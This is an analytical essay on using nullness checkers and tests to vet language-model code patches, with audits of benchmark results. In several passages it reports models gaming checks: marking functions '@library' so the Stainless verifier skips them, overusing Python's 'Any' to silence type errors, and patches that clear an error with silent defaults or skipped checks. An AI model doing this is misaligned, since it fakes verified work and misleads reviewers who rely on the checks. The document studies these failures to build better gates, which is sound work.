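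This approach would be hard to apply to nullness in Java. Ordinary checkers need a complete program, so someone would have to write a new tool that tracks null tests, annotations and the effects of method calls as the model writes. The method also needs access to the model's token probabilities, and it made generation 39% slower on HumanEval and 52% slower on MBPP. For now, checking finished patches is more practical.

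### Asking a model to use types

In *TypePilot*, Sternfeld, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2025) ask a model to write a Scala function, then to list the function's weaknesses, and then to rewrite it so that Scala's types rule them out. They put no checker in the loop. For a function that averages people's ages, the rewritten version defines a type for ages between 0 and 120, so no caller can pass a negative age.

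They scored the results by hand for a few small tasks. On 15 checks of how functions handled ordinary and awkward input, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B passed 8 with a plain prompt, 11 when the prompt asked for robust code that uses types, and all 15 with the three steps. CodeLlama 70B went from 5 to 9, but its matrix convolution function, which now checked for empty input, still gave wrong results for ordinary matrices. With so few tasks and one set of scores, this is weak evidence about how much the extra steps help, but the CodeLlama case shows that code can have careful types and still do the wrong calculation.

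The same researchers tried a much stricter tool, Stainless, which tries to prove that Scala code meets its specification. None of the models could reliably write code that it accepted. They mention a factorial program that did compile, but the model had marked the important functions `@library`, an annotation for code already verified elsewhere, so Stainless skipped them. The prompt hadn't suggested using this annotation, which works like `@SuppressWarnings("nullness")` on a method. Someone who saw only the clean result would have thought the program had been proved correct.

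The same problem occurs less visibly in Python. *Prompt Less, Infer More* (2026) compares two systems that use language models to add type annotations. A type checker reported similar numbers of errors for both, but one of them, AIDER, used the type `Any` by itself 82.3% more often. Like `any` in TypeScript, `Any` can remove an error without describing the code, so the difference doesn't show up in the error counts.

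### How far the results carry over

NullAway isn't sound, so the NullRepair study doesn't measure how many null pointer exceptions would get past a sound checker. The study's test failures include any problem that appeared after a patch, such as a new exception or a missing default, and the researchers didn't set out to count null errors that NullAway had missed. A stricter checker would have reported more errors in the same projects, which might have blocked some bad patches but would also have given the model more false positives to guess about.

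The task was also unusual because the model had to repair errors that annotations couldn't remove, in old code written without a checker in mind. Most patches have some other purpose, and many would never cause a nullness error. Those that did would often need only a simple null test in code the model had just written. A gate on everyday patches would therefore probably lead to a smaller share of harmful repairs than occurred in this study. The risk is greatest when the gate reports an error in older code and the model has to work out what null means there.

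The three projects used to design the flowchart don't seem to have inflated the results. Without them, NullRepair resolved 63.4% of the errors in the combined run (62.9% with them), and 0.26% of the tests failed (0.23% with them). The researchers used only one model, though, and newer and stronger ones exist. Those models might make better guesses about what a missing value means, but they might also be better at finding edits that satisfy the checker, and the data don't show which effect would be larger.

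Nobody appears to have repeated the study, and there seems to be no published experiment in which the Checker Framework's own Nullness Checker accepts or rejects a model's patches. NullRepair's code, patches and review scores are all public, and the repairs cost about 5 cents per error, so running the model in such an experiment would be cheap. Getting suitable projects would be harder, because a proper test of the guarantee needs projects that already pass the Nullness Checker with strict settings and no warnings, and the old codebases in these studies are far from that.

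## Which behaviour changes a nullness check can detect

NullAway accepted the harmful edits to `getChannel` and to the initial task status because a nullness checker examines only the new version of a program.

### Why one version is not enough

A semantic regression is a patch's unintended change to behavior that was correct before. The argument that a nullness checker can't recognize regressions in general has four steps:

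1. The checker's verdict depends on its settings and on one version of the source, including the annotations. What the files contained last week makes no difference.
2. Recognizing a regression takes the old version, the new version and some account of what the program should do.
3. Two versions can both pass the check and still return different results for the same input. Call them A and B.
4. A patch that turns A into B passes, and so does a patch that turns B into A. If A's result is the right one, the patch to B is a regression. If B's is right, the patch to A is. Either way, the checker accepts a regression.

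*VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (Lwin, 2026) points out that a new implementation can satisfy the old formal contract and still behave differently for its callers. A nullness signature is a very loose contract. Any method that takes a string and returns a string satisfies `String emailOf(String id)`, whatever the returned string contains.

Comparing the checker's warnings on the two versions doesn't solve this problem, because two versions that both pass have no warnings to compare. Some tools match warnings between versions to find the new ones, and *A Study of Static Warning Cascading Tools (Experience Paper)* (2023) examines several ways of doing this.

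### Five patches to `emailOf`

Suppose that `emailOf` is already in the project in its faulty form, `return find(id).email();`, and that `Mailer` uses it to build a list of recipients:

```java
void invite(String id) {
    recipients.add(directory.emailOf(id).trim());
}
```

Here are five patches a model might write when asked to clear the checker's error in `emailOf`. In the wrong-person patch, the model confuses `id` with `currentUser`, a string field that holds the signed-in user's id. The table covers the case where this user is in the directory and Java's assertions are off.

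| Patch | Checker's verdict | Known id | Unknown id | Effect on `invite` for an unknown id |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return `""` if there is no such person | Passes | Right address | Empty string | Adds an empty recipient |
| Return null, and change the return type to `@Nullable String` | Error in `Mailer` | Right address | Null | Null pointer exception, if the patch gets in |
| Throw `IllegalStateException` if there is no such person | Passes | Right address | `IllegalStateException` | Stops with that exception |
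| Return `castNonNull(find(id)).email()` | Passes | Right address | Null pointer exception, as before | Null pointer exception, as before |
| Look up `currentUser` and return that person's address | Passes | Wrong address | Wrong address | Invites the signed-in user |

The wrong-person patch is a regression, since known ids worked before. It passes the nullness check because `id` and `currentUser` are both non-null strings, so swapping them breaks no rule.

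The old program crashed on an unknown id, so there was no correct behaviour to preserve. The best choice depends on what the project needs, and the annotations don't indicate which one that is. If `invite` runs in a loop over a guest list, the `IllegalStateException` stops the loop at the first unknown guest. The empty string lets the loop finish, but that guest never gets an invitation and nobody finds out why.

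The checker reports an error for only one of the five patches, and that patch may well be the best. The error is in `invite`, where someone has to decide what to do about a missing guest. Any of the other four patches would let a model pass the check without making that decision.

### Changes that reach an annotated boundary

The checker catches many regressions that involve null, because a patch usually leaves most of the project's annotations unchanged, and these record part of what programmers intended in the old version. Each row below shows a regression that the checker reports and a similar one that it accepts.

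| Reported change | Where the error appears | Similar change that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the test `if (p == null)` that protects `p.email()` | At `p.email()` | Deleting a null test that protects `"Guest: " + name`, so the program prints "Guest: null" |
| Making `require`, declared to return `Person`, return null for people who have left | At the `return` statement | Making it return `new Person("")` for them |
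| Adding a constructor that doesn't set the non-null field `phone` | At the constructor | Having the constructor set `phone` to `""` |
| Changing an override from `greet(@Nullable Person p)` to `greet(Person p)`, when the parent's method accepts null | At the override | Keeping the signature but doing nothing when `p` is null |

Java's compiler already reports a `final` field that a constructor fails to set, so the nullness checker adds protection against this mistake only for non-final fields.

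In every reported change, a possibly null value reaches a dereference, or a return type, field or parameter that doesn't allow null. In the override, the parent's signature lets callers pass null, but the new parameter type doesn't allow it. In the changes that pass, the code replaces the null, ignores it or uses it where Java permits null, so no rule applies.

This also limits what better annotations can do. Correctly annotating every type in the project would let the checker distinguish null from non-null wherever the difference matters, but the checker still could not tell one non-null string from another, or one person object from another.

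### Checking new code against the old annotations

A patch can also move a boundary by editing an annotation. A stricter gate could save the annotations from the last accepted version and check the new code against them, so that the check uses some information about the old version.

Here is a regression that it would add to the ones already caught. Suppose that the original `emailOf` throws an `IllegalStateException` for an unknown id, and that its only caller writes the last line of a letter:

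```java
String footer(String id) {
    return "Reply to " + directory.emailOf(id);
}
```

Suppose a model changes `emailOf` to return null for people who have hidden their address, and changes the return type to `@Nullable String`. The ordinary check passes, as it did for the access log, but some letters now end with "Reply to null". If the gate instead checks the new code against the old return type, `String`, it rejects the patch because the new `return null` breaks the flow rule.

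Suppose the team had asked for hidden addresses, and the patch also makes `footer` leave out the line when there is no address. The program is correct, but the gate rejects it with the same error. The edit to `emailOf` is identical in both cases, so a gate that compares only its old and new signatures must accept both patches or reject both.

Keeping the old annotations unchanged would also reject some improvements. If a patch stops a method from ever returning null and then removes the callers' null tests, the checker would still use the old `@Nullable` return type and report an error in each of those callers. A better rule is to treat the new version of a method as if it overrode the old one. Changing a return type from `@Nullable String` to `String` would then pass, but the reverse would not.

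Even with that rule, the gate would reject some changes that the team wants, so sending weakened signatures to a reviewer makes more sense than blocking them. For manual work, the Checker Framework's developers similarly suggest saving the checker's output before changing an annotation and comparing it with the output afterwards, which avoids examining every caller by hand. That comparison wouldn't reveal the problem in `footer`, where the output is clean both times. Neither comparing outputs nor comparing signatures would reveal the empty string or the wrong person, because those patches leave the signature of `emailOf` unchanged.

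### What tests and proofs add

Tests supply the expected results that annotations leave out. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reproduction tests, which fail on the buggy version and pass after the fix, from regression tests, which check behaviour that should stay the same. For `emailOf`, a reproduction test would look up an unknown id, and a regression test would look up a known one and compare the address. The wrong-person patch could pass the reproduction test, depending on the result that test expects, but it would fail the regression test unless the known id belonged to the signed-in user.

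For an ordinary test, somebody has to choose each input and write down the right answer. Differential testing runs two versions of the code on the same inputs and reports where their results differ, so nobody has to write down the answers and a tool can generate the inputs automatically. *DiffTestGen* (2026) describes a system that prompts a language model for such tests and tells it which changed lines the tests haven't reached yet. The system counts changed lines in both versions, which should matter for null errors because a null check that a patch deletes exists only in the old version.

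Every successful bug fix changes a program's behaviour, so a difference in behaviour is not necessarily a mistake. Even a difference from a known good fix can be a false alarm. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 257 Java patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct. In generated tests, 16 of the patches behaved differently from the reference fix. On inspection, ten of these had been labelled wrongly and six were false alarms, some caused by inputs that the program was never meant to accept.

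Deciding whether a difference is a regression also requires knowing what the change was meant to do. *Testora* (2025) describes a system that generates tests to expose differences, then judges them using the natural-language description of the change. The description provides the information about intent that a nullness checker lacks, but in a much less reliable form. As with annotations, it helps little if the model that wrote the patch also wrote the description.

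An equivalence proof covers every input. Lwin's tool VeriPy tries to prove this condition for two versions of a Python function:

∀x. A_old(x) ⟹ ( A_new(x) ∧ O(M_old(x)) = O(M_new(x)) )

Here x is an input, A(x) means the version accepts x, and M(x) is what happens when it runs on x. O keeps only the returned value or the type of exception. In words, the new version must accept every input that the old one accepted, and for each of them return the same value or throw the same type of exception.

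For the directory, let x be an id together with the directory's contents. Awkwardly, only the non-null cast satisfies this condition, because it preserves the null pointer exception that the old version threw for an unknown id. The patches that return an empty string, return null or throw an `IllegalStateException` all fail, as does the wrong-person patch.

Exact equivalence therefore suits refactoring, where behaviour shouldn't change. For a repair, a team could require the same outcome only on inputs where the old version didn't throw a null pointer exception. Every patch except the wrong-person one would pass, and somebody would still have to choose what happens for an unknown id.

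Such proofs take a lot of work. One of Lwin's examples is a function in Django, a Python web framework, that writes a number in base 36 with the digits 0–9 and a–z. The old version produced the digits from left to right, and the new one produces them from right to left. Let D(n) be the correct string for n, r the part of the number still to convert, and s the string so far. The proof for the new version shows that this statement holds before every pass through the loop:

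D(n) = D(r) followed by s, as long as r > 0

At the start, r is n and s is empty, so the statement is true. Each pass keeps it true by moving the last digit of D(r) to the front of s and dividing r by 36, dropping the remainder. When r reaches 0, all the digits are in s. For n = 71, s becomes "z" and then "1z". A separate proof shows that the old version also returns D(n), so the two always agree. Both raise the same type of exception for a negative number.

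The function has 11 lines, and the comparison required 267 separate checks by a verifier called Dafny. A person or an agent also had to write the definition of D, the loop statements and several supporting lemmas. Lwin attempted ten comparisons from the histories of real projects and proved four, but only two of those four involved code that had changed. The condition also leaves out error messages, resource use and interference from other threads.

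*Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (2026) mentions another approach, regression verification, which uses bounded model checking to prove that two versions of a program are partially equivalent, meaning that they return the same result whenever both finish.

| Method | Inputs covered | What it compares the new version with | Patches to `emailOf` that it flags |
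|---|---|---|---|
| Nullness checker | All | Annotations | The one that returns null, at its caller |
| Regression tests | Those somebody chose | Expected results | Wrong person, and others if a test uses an unknown id |
| Differential testing | Those a tool generated | The old version | All except the cast, if the inputs include a known and an unknown id |
| Equivalence proof | All that the formal model admits | The old version | All except the cast |

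### How many wrong patches pass their tests

Ordinary tests may not catch everything the nullness checker misses. Several audits have examined model-written patches that passed a benchmark's tests. Most use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects. None counts null errors separately, but they give some idea of how many wrong patches remain after testing.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) tested 877 passing patches from three tools. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran all of the developers' tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed. They then had a model write tests to distinguish each patch from the developers' fix, and found differences in 260 (29.6%).

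The researchers inspected 77 of those 260 by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They couldn't decide which behaviour was right in the other 51, even with the issue, the tests and the developers' fix, so it's unsurprising that a tool with only the new code can't determine this either.

Half of the 22 incorrect patches were regressions. One was meant to stop SymPy, a mathematics library, from wrongly reporting imaginary coordinates when a program created a point with automatic evaluation turned off. The patch cleared the error by skipping the test for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off, so the library then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. Of the 77 patches, 13 differed from the developers' fix by explicitly handling extra situations, for instance with an added safety check, and a nullness gate encourages such edits.

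Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used a model to strengthen the benchmark's tests. The model wrote tests for code related to each fix, then wrote plausible but wrong patches so that the researchers could add tests to reject them. The 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of these. Some of those rejections may be unfair. The new tests for 53 of the 500 issues required details specific to the developers' fix before the researchers corrected them.

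They also classified 100 of the rejected patches by hand:

- 47 had faulty logic.
- 35 were incomplete fixes.
- 7 had type mismatches.
- 6 went wrong at boundary values.
- 5 had other errors, including one that was off by one.

A nullness checker for Python might catch some of the incomplete fixes, if they don't handle a missing value, but it would probably catch few of the logic errors. Most of the type mismatches would also need a different checker. In one case, 25 patches passed a database password to a function that accepts only strings, and the original test didn't include a numeric password. A nullness rule wouldn't apply here because a number isn't null.

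Benchmark tests can be too strict as well as too weak. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, are broken. Human reviewers most often chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and an agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%. Other tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions.

Project maintainers judge patches on more than whether they pass the tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human patches that the projects had merged. Some of the rejected patches broke other code or failed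 to fix the issue, but others only had poor style, so half overestimates how many patches behaved wrongly.

#### Patches that stop a crash

The closest parallel to a nullness gate is in C and C++, where agents repair memory errors that crash programs. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 such tasks. The usual test, which runs the patched program only on the one input known to crash it, overstated the agents' success rates by a factor of 1.83 on average, compared with a fuller test.

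Over 97% of the patches from the best three agents stopped the original crash. Between 75% and 82% still passed when the researchers added other crashing inputs, and about half passed when they also required the right behavior on harmless inputs. A sound checker for the same kind of crash would address the failures on other crashing inputs, because it covers every input. It would not address the wrong behavior on harmless inputs, which caused at least as large a drop. The tasks were harder than average, because the researchers chose errors whose cause lay outside the functions listed in the crash report.

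One error was in mruby, a version of the Ruby language. When a call has many arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into an array, but in one case it used the wrong limit and left them unpacked. The interpreter then treated an ordinary value as an array and read memory outside it. An agent added a check in the interpreter that the value was an array. This stopped the reported crash, but if the first argument is itself an array, the check passes and the program continues with the wrong arguments. The patch then hides the failure, much as the empty string does in `emailOf`.

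*CodeMechanic* (2026) reports a manual audit of 51 patches that had stopped a bad memory access. Seventeen behaved like the developers' repair, and 17 broke something the program was meant to do. The remaining 17 were acceptable as a stopgap, although patches of this type may silently mishandle malformed input.

#### Regressions by newer agents

Newer agents still break working code. In *TensorBench* (2026), which tests agents on a compiler-based framework for numerical computing, 16.1% to 36.7% of patches broke at least one existing test, depending on the agent. Codex 5.4 had the highest rate. It completed more tasks than its predecessor but also broke existing tests more often.

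Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the one before. Depending on the agent, a later request broke a previously passing test in 23% to 43% of attempts. The agents usually broke something they had written earlier in the chain. They submitted work once their own tests passed, and models asked to judge finished code were right only 53% of the time. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often.

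### Is a gate that misses most regressions useful?

Given these results, one could object that a nullness gate isn't worth using. Most of the wrong patches in the audits had faulty logic or were incomplete, and a checker that accepts the wrong person's address can't catch errors like that.

The answer is that tests cover many kinds of failure on a few inputs, while the checker covers one kind on all of them. Suppose that a patch throws a null pointer exception on a fraction q of inputs, and that a team runs n tests on inputs chosen at random. The probability that all of them miss the error is

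(1 − q)ⁿ

If one input in a thousand triggers the exception, 100 random tests miss it about 90% of the time, and 1,000 still miss it about 37% of the time. A sound checker never misses it if its conditions hold. Good testers choose inputs deliberately, and many would try an unknown id, but they have to think of it for each method, which the checker doesn't require.

A check for one kind of failure can also reject patches with faulty logic, because those patches may crash as well. Wu and colleagues describe Opad, a tool that looks only for crashes and memory errors and needs no expected results. It rejected 321 of 427 patches that researchers had labeled as passing the tests without fixing the bug. Those patches came from older repair programs, so the share would probably be lower for today's models. Adding Opad to one of those programs led to only one more correct repair, because Opad can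 reject patches but can't write correct ones.

A more serious objection is that the gate may make some patches worse, by pushing a model to replace a noticeable exception with a default value that people would miss. Cuadron and Gupta found a similar trade-off when they told agents that a request had failed verification and allowed one repair. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, but the share of chains with a broken test also rose, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

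The gate can reduce this risk by requiring a test with any patch that clears a nullness error. The test should run the code with the missing value and state the expected result, and someone other than the model should approve it. For `emailOf`, that means deciding what the function should return for an unknown id before the model starts looking for an edit that passes the check.
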